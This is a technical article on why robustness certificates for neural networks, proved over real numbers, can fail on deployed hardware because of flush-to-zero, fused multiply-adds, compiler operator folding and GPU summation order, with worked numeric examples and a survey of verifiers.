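# When a verified neural network runs on different arithmetic: flush-to-zero, fused kernels and reduced-precision hardware

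## What a robustness verifier proves and what a deployed network computes

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel intensities of an image, and returns a score for each of several classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A change to the input that a person would hardly notice can change the prediction. Programs called robustness verifiers try to prove that no such change exists around a given input. Most of these proofs are about a function on the real numbers, but a deployed network runs on a particular processor, with a limited-precision number format, a particular set of libraries and a particular order of operations. Its scores differ slightly from those of the real-number function, so a proof about that function does not automatically hold for the deployed network.

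### The robustness property

Write N(x) for the scores that a network gives an input x. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, define local robustness at x, for a perturbation size ε, as follows:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax N(x′) = argmax N(x)

Here argmax returns the class with the highest score, and the norm measures the largest change to any single coordinate, so the perturbation region is a box around x. With pixel intensities between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, all pixels may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range. Other work uses Euclidean distance, which makes the region a ball. A certificate is a verifier's statement that the property holds for one x and one ε.

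Margins, the score of the predicted class minus the score of each rival, are often easier to work with. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, add this subtraction to the network as one more layer and call the result f(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights. The verifier must then prove that f(x; θ) ≥ 0 throughout the region.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. Completeness can require a lot of computation because the exact problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so many verifiers are incomplete. Users rely on soundness. A verifier that often returns "unknown" is unhelpful, but one that issues a false certificate has certified an input that the running network misclassifies after a permitted change.

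### Bound propagation on two neurons

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute a range containing every value each neuron can take. For example, a toy network has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b). ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin of class A over class B is m = 2·h2 − h1 − 1. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 1.0, so m = 0.8 and the network predicts A.

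Now let each input move by ε = 0.1:

1. The inputs lie in a ∈ [0.5, 0.7] and b ∈ [0.3, 0.5].
2. Adding intervals end to end gives a + b ∈ [0.8, 1.2]. Subtraction pairs opposite ends and gives a − b ∈ [0.0, 0.4]. ReLU changes neither range, because neither contains a negative number.
3. The margin is at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.4 − 1 = 0.2 and at most 2 × 1.2 − 0 − 1 = 1.4.

The lower bound is positive, so the verifier issues a certificate. The bound is below the true minimum of 0.4 because it combines the smallest a + b, which requires a = 0.5, with the largest a − b, which requires a = 0.7, and no input satisfies both. At ε = 0.15, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.1, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the true minimum is 0.2.

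Better methods recover the information that intervals lose. One method carries formulas in the inputs through the layers instead of ranges. For example, the margin is exactly a + 3b − 1 when a ≥ b. Another method, branch and bound, splits the problem into cases. With ε = 0.15, m ≥ 0.2 when a ≥ b, and m ≥ 0.4 when a < b, where h1 is zero, so the two cases together prove robustness. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both methods and took first place in the field's annual contest, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

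The arithmetic above was exact, but a computer would introduce rounding error at the first step, because 0.7 and 0.3 have no finite binary expansion.

### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number has the form s × 2^k, where the significand s has a fixed number of binary digits and k is the exponent. Float32, the default in the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow, uses one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the significand. An implicit leading 1 brings the precision to 24 bits. Because the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is 2^-23 just above 1 and grows to 2 just above 2^24. When an exact result falls into a gap, the processor by default rounds it to the nearer neighbour, or in a tie to the one whose last binary digit is zero. The largest relative error this can cause is the unit roundoff,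 u.

Float32 has a minimum exponent, so the smallest positive number it can represent with a full-length significand, called the smallest normal number, is 2^-126. Below that, the IEEE 754 standard provides subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits and reach down to 2^-149. Keeping them is the default, called gradual underflow, but some runtimes replace them with zero (flush-to-zero).

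Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adopts the standard model of a single rounded operation. If fl(x op y) is the computed result, then

fl(x op y) = (x op y)(1 + d) + e

where |d| ≤ u and |e| is at most half the smallest subnormal number. The term d covers ordinary rounding. The term e covers products and quotients that land among the subnormals, where no relative bound holds; for sums and differences it is zero, because a subnormal sum of two floating-point numbers is always representable. The model presupposes rounding to nearest, gradual underflow and no overflow.

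| Format | Precision (bits) | Unit roundoff u | Smallest normal number | Limit on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 2^-14 ≈ 6.1 × 10^-5 | 2^-25 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 2^-126 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-38 | 2^-150 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 2^-1022 ≈ 2.2 × 10^-308 | 2^-1075 |

Errors of this size would not invalidate the toy network's certificate, which has a margin of 0.2, because a few float32 operations on numbers near 1 introduce an error of less than a millionth. But u limits the error relative to each intermediate result, which can be far larger than the final answer. For example, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in float32 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 lies exactly halfway between the neighbours 2^24 and 2^24 + 2, and the tie goes to 2^24. Float64 gives 1, as does float32 when the sum is reordered as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. The order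 matters because floating-point addition is not associative.

Rounding can also destroy a property that holds exactly over the reals. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases over the reals as x grows. In float32, the result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 larger. Adding 1 takes the denominator past 16, where the gaps between float32 numbers double, and rounding makes the denominator grow by more than the numerator. A proof over the reals that SoftSign is non-decreasing therefore does not hold for the float32 code.

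### Three objects under one name

People use the word "network" for at least three different things. The first is the real-number function f(x; θ) of the textbooks.

Another function is the network under an assumed floating-point semantics, which specifies a format, a rounding rule and perhaps an order of additions. This function maps floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs. Murray's theory concerns a function of this kind, in which the result of every operation is rounded separately to nearest, with gradual underflow.

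Szász and colleagues write the deployed execution as r(x; θ, E), where E is the whole environment: number format, hardware, software optimisations, the order of operations and any randomness in these. If the environment varies from run to run, as it does when parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, one input can have several outputs, so they define r(x; θ, E) as the set of all outputs with non-zero probability. For the float32 sum of 2^24, 1 and −2^24 in an environment that permits any order, the set is {0, 1}.

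The deployed verification problem follows directly. Let X be the inputs that the format can represent. The task is to prove that

for every x in X within ε of the given input, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0

This problem differs from the real-number problem because rounding can change the result in either direction. It can push a small positive margin below zero, or turn a slightly negative margin into zero, so that an input that violates the property in real arithmetic satisfies it on the deployed network.

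Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the difference between the network that is verified and the one that runs the implementation gap. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, an exchange format that lists the layers and weights, and researchers tend to assume that whatever they prove about the file holds for the implementation. But the file does not fix the order of additions, and the software that executes it may choose among several convolution algorithms at run time, merge layers for speed, or split the work across threads. Even single operations are loosely defined. In 2024, Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation of convolution had no mathematical definition, only a sentence saying roughly that the operator takes an input and a filter and computes the output.

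Jia and Rinard (2020) noted in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that the robustness property has no exact meaning until someone specifies the computation bit by bit. Without such a specification, they took five convolution routines available through PyTorch as candidate definitions, two for CPUs and three for NVIDIA GPUs. On a test set of handwritten digits, the first layer's outputs already differed between routines.

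### Two kinds of soundness, two places for rounding

A verifier can be sound in two senses. Szász and colleagues call it theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier calculates in floating point. They call it practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Plainer names are "sound for the real-number model" and "sound for the deployed execution". The three-term sum has a real value of 1, so a verifier that reports the interval [1, 1] is sound for the real-number model. If the deployed code adds from left to right in float32, the output is 0, which is outside the interval, so the verifier is not sound for the deployed execution.

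Rounding occurs both in the verifier's own calculation and in the network's execution, as Murray sets out. Reliable remedies for the first have long existed. A verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one, or it can avoid rounding altogether by calculating with exact fractions. Neither remedy accounts for rounding in the network's execution. A verifier that computes the toy network's margin bound in exact fractions gets a correct bound, but on a function that nobody deploys. Szász and colleagues report that readers often mistake their argument for a complaint about imprecise verifiers. They explain that verifying in full precision would not solve the problem unless the network also ran in full precision.

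Descriptions of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, show how easily a verifier's own rounding can be confused with the network's. In the 2026 competition report, its developers describe it as maintaining "floating-point soundness on CPU". In the tool's own paper, Lemesle and colleagues define the network by real-number operations and choose the most pessimistic rounding at each step of the analysis so that it is sound with respect to real arithmetic. On that description, PyRAT accounts for rounding in its own calculation, but its proof does not cover rounding in the network. Users can also switch this protection off for speed, and it is not available on graphics processors.

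### What current verifiers assume

Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2 and NNV as assuming real arithmetic in both the verifier and the network. These tools make up much of the field and include four of the top six of 2026. The sources partly disagree about α,β-CROWN. Szász and colleagues count CROWN, its underlying bound-propagation method, among those that handle their own rounding and bound the real-number output correctly. But Jia and Rinard had already built networks on which floating-point error led CROWN to wrong results, which favours Murray's reading. Nobody claims that α,β-CROWN covers the rounding in the network. PyRAT is the only one of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition whose developers mention floating-point soundness.

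A smaller group of verifiers aims to cover the network as it executes. DeepZ and DeepPoly, two methods in the ERAN toolkit from ETH Zurich, widen the interval at each operation by an error term sized for the floating-point format. Murray accepts them as sound for floating-point execution, but Szász and colleagues dispute this for environments where the order of operations varies. General-purpose software verifiers such as CBMC and ESBMC analyze the network as a C program, with the number types and operation order that the code prescribes. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small neural-network programs and found that, on average, they returned a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%.

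| Verifier | Rounding in its own calculation | Rounding in the network's execution |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | disputed | not covered |
| Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA, NeVer2, NNV | not covered | not covered |
| PyRAT (CPU, sound mode) | covered by outward rounding | not covered, by the definition in its paper |
| DeepZ, DeepPoly (ERAN) | covered | claimed; disputed when the order of operations varies |
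| CBMC, ESBMC | reason in floating point directly | covered for the C program as written |

Researchers have begun to state this assumption openly. Users write properties for verifiers in the VNN-LIB language, and its second version requires them to declare a number type. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) includes a special type, "real", which lets the verifier treat the network as a real-number function. A user who declares it accepts that the answer may be wrong for the network as executed. A user who declares float32 instead requests verification of the floating-point network, but that request is only as precise as the definition of the network's file format, and ONNX still has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing formal semantics for a subset of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

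The competition has had to settle the same question to decide whether a counterexample is real. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) records cases in which the same counterexample gave different outputs on different hardware, so that it violated the property during verification but not when the organisers replayed it. One of the competition's two sets of results therefore allowed a tolerance of 10^-6. In 2026 the organisers fixed a reference environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, and accepted a counterexample as proof against a rival tool only if it violated the property there with no tolerance. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a right one, but the organisers can detect a false certificate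 only when another tool finds an input that violates the property in the reference environment. A certificate that fails only on a graphics processor, or only under a different order of additions, therefore scores as correct.

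## Tests of runtimes: very small numbers replaced by zero

Some runtimes follow standard floating point except that they replace subnormal numbers with zero. In float32, these are the nonzero numbers below 2^-126 in magnitude. The replacement usually changes a network's scores by far less than ordinary rounding does, but it can change the prediction if a later layer multiplies by a large enough factor.

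### One mode for results, another for operands

With flush-to-zero (FTZ), the processor returns zero whenever the result of an operation is subnormal. For example, 1.5 × 2^-126 and 2^-126 are both normal float32 numbers, but their difference, 2^-127, is subnormal. The processor returns this difference exactly under gradual underflow but returns 0 under FTZ, even though the two numbers differ.

Denormals-are-zero (DAZ) treats subnormal operands as zero ("denormal" is an older word for subnormal). Suppose a network multiplies a stored weight of 2^-130 by 2^20. The product, 2^-110, is a normal number, so FTZ alone doesn't change it. With DAZ, the processor reads the weight as zero, so the product is 0.

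Neither mode changes the stored bits. The Python discussion forum thread *Gevent breaks floating point subnormals* gives an example in which a process with both modes on builds the smallest float64 subnormal from its raw bits. The number behaves like 0.0 in almost every operation, but its stored bits are still those of a subnormal. Inspecting the weights in memory therefore doesn't show whether the processor treats them as zero.

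### Why the modes exist and who sets them

Both modes exist for speed. Many CPUs handle subnormals in microcode, a slow internal routine that flushing avoids, as kristerw (2021) explains in *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math*. The slowdown can be large for a trained network. The published weights of one image classifier, a 101-layer ResNeXt, include subnormals. In PyTorch's *Inductor cpp wrapper*, a change to the code that compiles PyTorch models, the developers timed this network on a single thread of an Intel server CPU. A run took 13.8 seconds without flushing and 0.45 seconds with it, so they added a linker option that switches flushing on. In the forum thread *Conv2D is very slow on trained weights (vs random weights)*, a user reported that a convolution sometimes took 30 times longer with trained weights than with random ones, until they turned flushing on.

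On x86 processors, bit 15 of the MXCSR control register turns on FTZ and bit 6 turns on DAZ. Each thread has its own copy of the register, and once a program sets these bits, they apply to all later floating-point instructions on that thread that use the register, whichever library the instructions come from. Intel documents a compiler option that sets both modes when the main program starts, and threads that the process creates later inherit them. Changing the setting on one thread does not affect threads that are already running, so two threads in the same process can treat the same subnormal differently.

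An ONNX file does not specify whether very small numbers are replaced by zero, so the same file can run either way, depending on the thread's floating-point settings.

On NVIDIA's graphics processors, by contrast, the compiler chooses for each instruction whether to flush subnormals to zero, so one network can call some kernels that flush and others that do not. According to NVIDIA's developer blog, flushing does not affect the speed of additions, multiplications and multiply-adds. It does speed up functions such as the reciprocal square root, because the hardware for them does not support subnormals.

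### Runtimes and devices that flush

Murray tested TensorFlow by running single multiplications and additions and comparing each result with an independently computed, correctly rounded reference. In float16, TensorFlow matched the standard exactly. In float32 and float64, it turned on both FTZ and DAZ, and Murray found no supported way to turn them off. The float16 results probably matched because CPUs usually convert float16 numbers to float32, where every nonzero float16 number is normal and so is not flushed. For the certification experiments, Murray used NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing, instead of TensorFlow, running the networks one operation at a time after checking that NumPy followed the standard.

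According to PyTorch's documentation for *torch.set_flush_denormal*, a program can use this function to turn flushing on and off while it runs, on x86 processors with the SSE3 instructions and on 64-bit Arm processors. Flushing changes the float64 number 10^-323 to 0, where PyTorch would otherwise keep a subnormal close to it. Compiling a model can also turn flushing on, even if the user never calls the function, because of the linker option that PyTorch's developers added for the ResNeXt.

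NVIDIA's *nvcc Compiler Switches* lists the flag `-ftz=true`, which flushes subnormals to zero. Users in the forum thread *Default flush to zero mode on Fermi?* cite the programming guide as saying that flushing is off by default. A reply in another thread, *-arch sm_13 vs -arch sm_20 (sm_20 slower on C2050)*, confirms that the broader flag `-use_fast_math` turns on flushing along with less precise division and square roots. In Numba, which compiles Python functions into GPU kernels, setting `fastmath=True` flushes subnormals and also merges multiplications with additions, according to Numba's *CUDA Fast Math*.

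On AMD's MI200 accelerators, the instructions that multiply float16 and bfloat16 matrices flush subnormal inputs and outputs to zero, but those for float32 and float64 do not, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the exponent range of float32 but only 8 bits of precision. No other AMD device that PyTorch supports flushes in this way. For float16, AMD's libraries offer an alternative that converts the inputs to bfloat16, adds in float32 and converts the result back to float16. PyTorch uses this alternative by default when it computes gradients, because flushing can stop training from converging. For the forward pass, which produces the predictions, PyTorch uses the original flushing instructions by default.

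A user can set environment variables to use the alternative in the forward pass too, but bfloat16 has three fewer bits of precision than float16. Converting an input to bfloat16 can therefore introduce a relative error of up to 2^-8, eight times the float16 limit of 2^-11. Either choice departs from the float16 arithmetic that a verifier would assume.

Flushing matters more in float16 because its smallest normal number, 2^-14, is about 0.00006. If a layer's weights follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, roughly one weight in 400 is subnormal in float16, and an MI200 reads it as zero. In float32, the same distribution would almost never produce a subnormal weight.

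### Libraries that change the setting for a whole process

A program can also start flushing without anyone choosing it. The compiler option `-ffast-math` permits faster arithmetic that breaks the IEEE rules, and the optimisation level `-Ofast` includes it. For years, the compilers GCC and Clang added a start-up routine that set both MXCSR bits when either option was used. They added it even to shared libraries, which other programs load while running, so loading such a library changed the arithmetic of everything that later ran on that thread.

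Poplawski (2015), in *-ffast-math issues*, observed in a debugger that loading libopenjpeg, a library for JPEG 2000 images, set the DAZ and FTZ bits in the register. The bits stayed on for all later code, whether or not it used the library. Blender, a 3D graphics program, had the same fault. Its *Fix #111162* traces display errors to one library of rendering kernels that had switched on both modes for the whole program.

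In the most thorough investigation, *Someone's Been Messing With My Subnormals!* (2022), moyix imported a language model from Hugging Face's Transformers library and got a NumPy warning that the smallest subnormal was zero. The Python process had loaded 158 shared libraries. moyix loaded each one in a fresh process and found that the cause was gevent, a networking package that does not need fast arithmetic. Its maintainers had tried to fix the problem by adding `-fno-fast-math`, but this option does not cancel `-Ofast`.

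moyix then searched about 2.4 million libraries on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, for the exact machine code of the start-up routine, and found it in 5,830. They came from only 49 packages, but more than 2,500 others could pull in one of those, some with over a million downloads a month. The 49 include CTranslate2, which runs translation models, and Intel's Neural Compressor, which shrinks neural networks. The search matched only one byte pattern in Linux packages for x86, so the true number may be higher. It also counted old releases, which many users no longer install.

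Java's developers faced the same problem, because Java guarantees gradual underflow. Haley (2023), in *DSO created with -ffast-math breaks Java floating-point arithmetic*, proposed saving the control register before loading a library and restoring it afterwards. Haley conceded that this fix was incomplete because a library can load another one later.

GCC stopped adding the routine to shared libraries in version 13. The problem affected 64-bit Arm processors as well as x86, and a separate commit, GCC's *aarch64*, made the same change for Arm. Clang followed with LLVM's *Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default* (2024). Libraries built before these changes still contain the routine. A main program built with `-Ofast` also still switches on both modes for every library it uses, as trofi points out in *-Ofast and -ffast-math non-local effects*.

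During the review of the Clang change, one developer argued that flushing had brought no speed benefit since about 2011, so even fast-math programs could do without it. Kaylor (2024) disagreed, saying that flushing could still make a significant difference. PyTorch's timings support Kaylor. Flushing made the test network about 30 times faster on a processor from a generation that Intel launched in 2021.

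The compiler change also affects PyTorch, whose developers turned on flushing by linking compiled models, which are shared libraries, with `-ffast-math`. In GCC 13 and later, that flag should no longer turn on flushing when linking a shared library. Two users with the same model and PyTorch release could therefore get different treatment of subnormals if one has GCC 13 or later and the other has an older version.

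### A four-layer network that flushing breaks

Consider a network with one input x and four layers of one neuron each, with weights 2^-70, 2^-70, 2^127 and 2^13. The exponents sum to zero, so in real arithmetic the network gives class A a score of exactly x, for positive x. Class B always scores 0.5. At x = 1 the values are:

| After layer | Weight | Real arithmetic | Float32, gradual underflow | Float32, FTZ |
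|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^-70 | 2^-70 | 2^-70 | 2^-70 |
| 2 | 2^-70 | 2^-140 | 2^-140 (subnormal) | 0 |
| 3 | 2^127 | 2^-13 | 2^-13 | 0 |
| 4 | 2^13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If x varies by up to 0.1 in either direction, A scores between 0.9 and 1.1 in real arithmetic, so its margin over B is at least 0.4. With gradual underflow, the second layer's output is rounded to a multiple of 2^-149, the smallest positive subnormal, and the last two layers multiply it by 2^140. A's score is therefore x rounded to the nearest multiple of 2^-9. The error is at most 2^-10, or about 0.001, so A still wins throughout the region.

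With FTZ, A scores 0 throughout the region and B wins. DAZ alone has the same effect, because the third layer reads its subnormal input as zero. The verifier's result, that A's margin stays above 0.4, is false for every input it covers.

A single run of the deployed network at x = 1 would expose this error, since the answer there is already B. A small change to the weights hides it from that test. With weights 2^-63, 2^-63, 2^113 and 2^13, the second layer's output is x × 2^-126. At the certified input, x = 1, this is exactly the smallest normal number, so FTZ does not change it, A scores 1 and the network gives the expected answer. At x = 0.99 the output is subnormal, so FTZ replaces it with zero, A scores 0 and the prediction wrongly flips to B.

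Ordinary training would hardly produce a weight of 2^113, but anyone who supplies a model file can write one into it.

### Larger error constants

Murray's repair keeps the form of the standard error model but enlarges the bound on its absolute error term, e. A flush happens only when the exact result is smaller in magnitude than the smallest normal number, which Murray calls λ, so the error is below λ however large the operands are. In float32, λ is 2^-126, whereas rounding to the nearest subnormal causes an error of at most 2^-150.

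Additions also need an absolute error term, because FTZ can discard a subnormal sum, as in the subtraction above. A dot product of length n in a layer takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, so up to 2n − 1 operations can each lose λ. The factor 1 + γₙ, where γₙ = (1 + u)^n − 1, allows for relative rounding errors that build up over n operations.

| Absolute error in float32 | Gradual underflow | FTZ and DAZ |
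|---|---|---|
| One multiplication | 2^-150 | 2^-126 |
| One addition | 0 | 2^-126 |
| Dot product of length n | (1 + γₙ) × n × 2^-150 | (1 + γₙ) × (2n − 1) × 2^-126 |
| Network input with k coordinates (Euclidean norm) | 0 | √k × 2^-126 |

The last row covers DAZ, which can set a subnormal input coordinate to zero. The verifier must allow for this error even if the certified input has no subnormal coordinates, because another input in the perturbation region might. The verifier makes no such allowance for weights and biases, so it has to check that none of them is subnormal. The ResNeXt that PyTorch's developers timed would fail this check. One solution is to replace the subnormal weights with zeros before verification, which doesn't change the network's scores under DAZ.

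Murray's certification check subtracts the accumulated error from the margin, once for the certified input and once for the region around it. In the first four-layer example, the decisive error arises in the second layer, and the later layers multiply it by 2^140:

1. With the gradual-underflow constant, the error is 2^-150 × 2^140 = 2^-10. Subtracting it twice from 0.4 leaves about 0.398, so a verifier that measures the margin on a standard-conforming machine certifies class A. The certificate is correct there but false if the network then runs with FTZ.
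2. With the FTZ constant, the error is 2^-126 × 2^140 = 2^14, or 16,384. The verifier refuses.

The hidden variant gives 2^-24 and 1 because its later layers multiply by only 2^126. The verifier again certifies with the smaller constant but not with the larger one.

Every operation that obeys the gradual-underflow model also obeys the model with larger constants, so a certificate based on the larger constants holds with or without flushing. It also holds when only some operations flush, for example because threads have different settings. The deployer therefore doesn't need to know what state a library left the processor in. However, a verifier using the larger constants sometimes rejects a network unnecessarily. It rejects the four-layer network even for a machine with gradual underflow, where A wins.

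For ordinary float32 networks, the flush term is negligible. In a layer with 512 inputs, it is about 1,023 × 2^-126, or 1.2 × 10^-35, for one neuron. The relative rounding term is about 3 × 10^-5 times the sum of the absolute products. Even if later layers amplified the flush error ten-billion-fold, it would reach only about 10^-25.

In float16, λ is 2^-14, and the same layer has a flush term of about 0.08 per neuron, compared with 0.00002 under gradual underflow. Errors that large in every neuron of every layer could exceed a margin. However, the extension makes no practical difference in float16, because the relative rounding terms are already too large for Murray's method to certify anything, even without flushing.

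The extension to flushing is less rigorously verified than the rest of the theory. Murray checked the gradual-underflow results in Rocq, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, but derived the FTZ constants only on paper. The machine-checked arguments about overflow and accumulated error are specific to gradual underflow, so substituting the FTZ constants would not extend the proof to flushing. FTZ can make a value larger by discarding a subnormal term that would have cancelled part of it, so the old overflow condition cannot be reused unchanged. Murray would have to rebuild the proof around a general error model that has gradual underflow and flushing as special cases.

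## Tests of runtimes: fused operations and kernels chosen at run time

Flushing changes only very small values. Compilers and libraries change the arithmetic on values of ordinary size too, by merging operations and adding the terms of a sum in whatever order runs fastest.

### One rounding or two

A fused multiply-add (FMA) is a single instruction that computes ab + c and rounds once. Without it, the processor rounds the product ab and then rounds the sum. The two results can differ completely when ab and c nearly cancel. For example, suppose a program computes a × a − c in float32, with a = 1 + 2^-12 and c = 1 + 2^-11. The exact square of a is 1 + 2^-11 + 2^-24, so an FMA returns 2^-24. Separate operations round the square to 1 + 2^-11 and return 0.

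1. With two roundings, the processor first has to fit the square into float32. It lies exactly halfway between 1 + 2^-11 and the next float32 number, and the tie goes to 1 + 2^-11. Subtracting c leaves 0.
2. With an FMA, the processor subtracts c from the exact square. The result is 2^-24, which needs no rounding.

A later weight can make this difference change the prediction. Suppose a hidden neuron has zero input weights and a bias of a, so it outputs a for every input. The next neuron multiplies this by a and adds a bias of −c, and class A's score is the result times 2^24. Class B always scores 0.5. In real arithmetic, A scores 1 for every input, so a verifier can certify A for any perturbation size. The certificate holds if the processor uses an FMA for the second neuron. If the processor rounds the product and the sum separately, A scores 0 and B wins for every input.

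Even when the hardware is known to use FMAs, the result can depend on the order in which terms are added. Suppose −c is instead another term in the same dot product, computed as c times a weight of −1. If the loop adds this term first, the running sum is −c when it reaches a × a, and the FMA returns 2^-24. If a × a comes first, the loop rounds the square to 1 + 2^-11 before adding −c, and the result is 0.

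A dot product of n terms takes n roundings with fused multiply-adds (FMAs) and 2n − 1 without. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* that the programmer sometimes chooses whether to use FMAs, but often the compiler or a closed library does. According to Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ordinary FMA instructions on NVIDIA's GPUs follow IEEE 754 and give the same bits for the same operands on every generation. The matrix units on the same chips round differently.

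### Operators merged before the network runs

A deep-learning compiler translates a trained model into code for a particular device. It merges neighbouring operators into one kernel to reduce memory traffic, and computes constants in advance where it can. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) used the compiler TVM on a network of two operators that computed ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. The compiled version computed 0.1x + 0.2, with a new stored weight and bias.

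The two expressions are mathematically equal, but float32 cannot represent any of these decimals exactly. The stored 0.3 minus the stored 0.1 falls exactly halfway between two float32 numbers, about 0.200000003 and 0.200000018, and rounds to the larger. A compiler that does this subtraction in float32 therefore stores a bias of about 0.200000018 instead of 0.200000003, the float32 number nearest to 0.2. At x = 2, the original network returns about 0.400000006 and the compiled one about 0.400000036.

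Folding changes the network's real-number function as well as its rounding. The compiled network's bias differs from the exact difference of the original constants by 2^-27, so part of this gap would remain even if the compiled network ran in exact arithmetic.

Image classifiers undergo the same change on a larger scale. Batch normalisation rescales each channel of a convolution's output z using a stored mean μ, variance σ², scale γ and shift β, with a small constant δ to prevent division by zero:

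y = γ(z − μ) / √(σ² + δ) + β

Since z = Wx + b, a compiler can remove this layer by storing new convolution parameters:

W′ = γW / √(σ² + δ)

b′ = γ(b − μ) / √(σ² + δ) + β

TVM's two-operator case has this form, with γ = 1, β = 0, μ = 0.1 and a square root equal to 1.0. Computing W′ in float32 takes an addition, a square root, a division and a multiplication, so each new weight can have a relative error of about 3.5u, or 2 × 10^-7. A verifier that reads the original file uses weights that the deployed network no longer contains. Reading the folded weights instead is often difficult because compilers typically produce a stripped binary, as Chen and colleagues note.

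Chen and colleagues also compared three compilers on ordinary image classifiers, and no compiled network reproduced all of the original network's scores exactly. One of the three was ONNX Runtime, the reference environment of the 2026 verification competition.

Users sometimes also alter the network before giving it to the verifier. The first version of the VNN-LIB language allowed only one network per query, so people who needed several merged their ONNX files first. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file differs from the files that run in deployment.

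Fused attention leaves the trained weights alone but adds operations that the file does not contain. Attention, the central operation of transformer networks, compares a query with a list of keys, turns the resulting scores s_t into positive weights with the softmax function, and averages the value vectors v_t using those weights. Softmax normally subtracts the largest score first to avoid overflow, which requires all the scores at once. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention read the keys in blocks instead. They keep a running maximum m, a running denominator ℓ and a running output O, and they rescale the old totals whenever the maximum rises. Yang and colleagues write the step for block j as follows:

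m_j = max(m_(j−1), largest score in the block)

α_j = 2^(m_(j−1) − m_j)

ℓ_j = α_j ℓ_(j−1) + Σ 2^(s_t − m_j)

O_j = α_j O_(j−1) + Σ 2^(s_t − m_j) v_t

The output is the final O divided by the final ℓ. The block width can affect this result in floating point, though not in exact arithmetic, because each rescaling can round every element of O and narrower blocks require more rescalings. For example, 4,096 keys take 64 blocks at a width of 64 and 32 at a width of 128. If a block contains no new maximum, α is 1 and the multiplication is exact. Whether this happens depends on the input, so two inputs in the same perturbation region can be rounded differently. The kernel also rounds the softmax weights to the input format, often 16 bits, before multiplying them by the values. The only constant it changes is the factor that scales the scores, which it multiplies by log₂ e because GPUs compute powers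 of two faster than powers of e.

### How a GPU orders a sum

Identical parameters and instructions still leave the order of additions open. The numbers 1, 2^24, 1 and −2^24 have a real sum of 2, but float32 gives three different answers:

| Division of work | Grouping | Float32 result |
|---|---|---|
| One thread, in order | ((1 + 2^24) + 1) − 2^24 | 0 |
| Two threads, half the list each | (1 + 2^24) + (1 − 2^24) | 1 |
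| Two threads, alternate terms | (1 + 1) + (2^24 − 2^24) | 2 |

A GPU divides a long sum among many threads. NVIDIA's hardware runs threads in groups of 32 called warps, and several warps make up a block. Yang and colleagues describe the summation tree in three levels. Each thread adds the values in its own registers, the threads of a warp then exchange and combine their partial sums, and the warps of a block combine theirs through shared memory. Changing the number of threads, the number of values each thread holds or the number of warps can change the tree.

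Matrix multiplication is less sensitive to these settings. A kernel divides the output matrix into tiles and assigns each tile to a block of threads. Every output element has its own accumulator, so a tile's height and width determine which thread computes an element but not the order in which its terms are added. On matrix units, the number of terms per pass of the loop doesn't matter either, because the accumulator carries over from one pass to the next. Block size does matter in fused attention, where each block ends with a rescaling, and chunk size matters in ordinary sums, where changing it regroups the terms.

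A technique called split-K does change the result of a matrix product. When the output has so few tiles that most of the GPU would be idle, the kernel cuts each dot product into parts, gives the parts to different blocks and adds the partial sums at the end. Cooper and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.9 to 5.6 times from this on five typical layer shapes. They also tested all 72 combinations of 18 tile configurations and four split factors, and got only four distinct outputs. With five split factors, every shape they tested gave five distinct outputs. The result also depends on the format of the partial sums, which some kernels round to 16 bits before the final addition.

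Tile shape still has an indirect effect. Some kernels set the split factor based on the number of tiles to spread over the GPU's processors, so changing the tile size can change the split.

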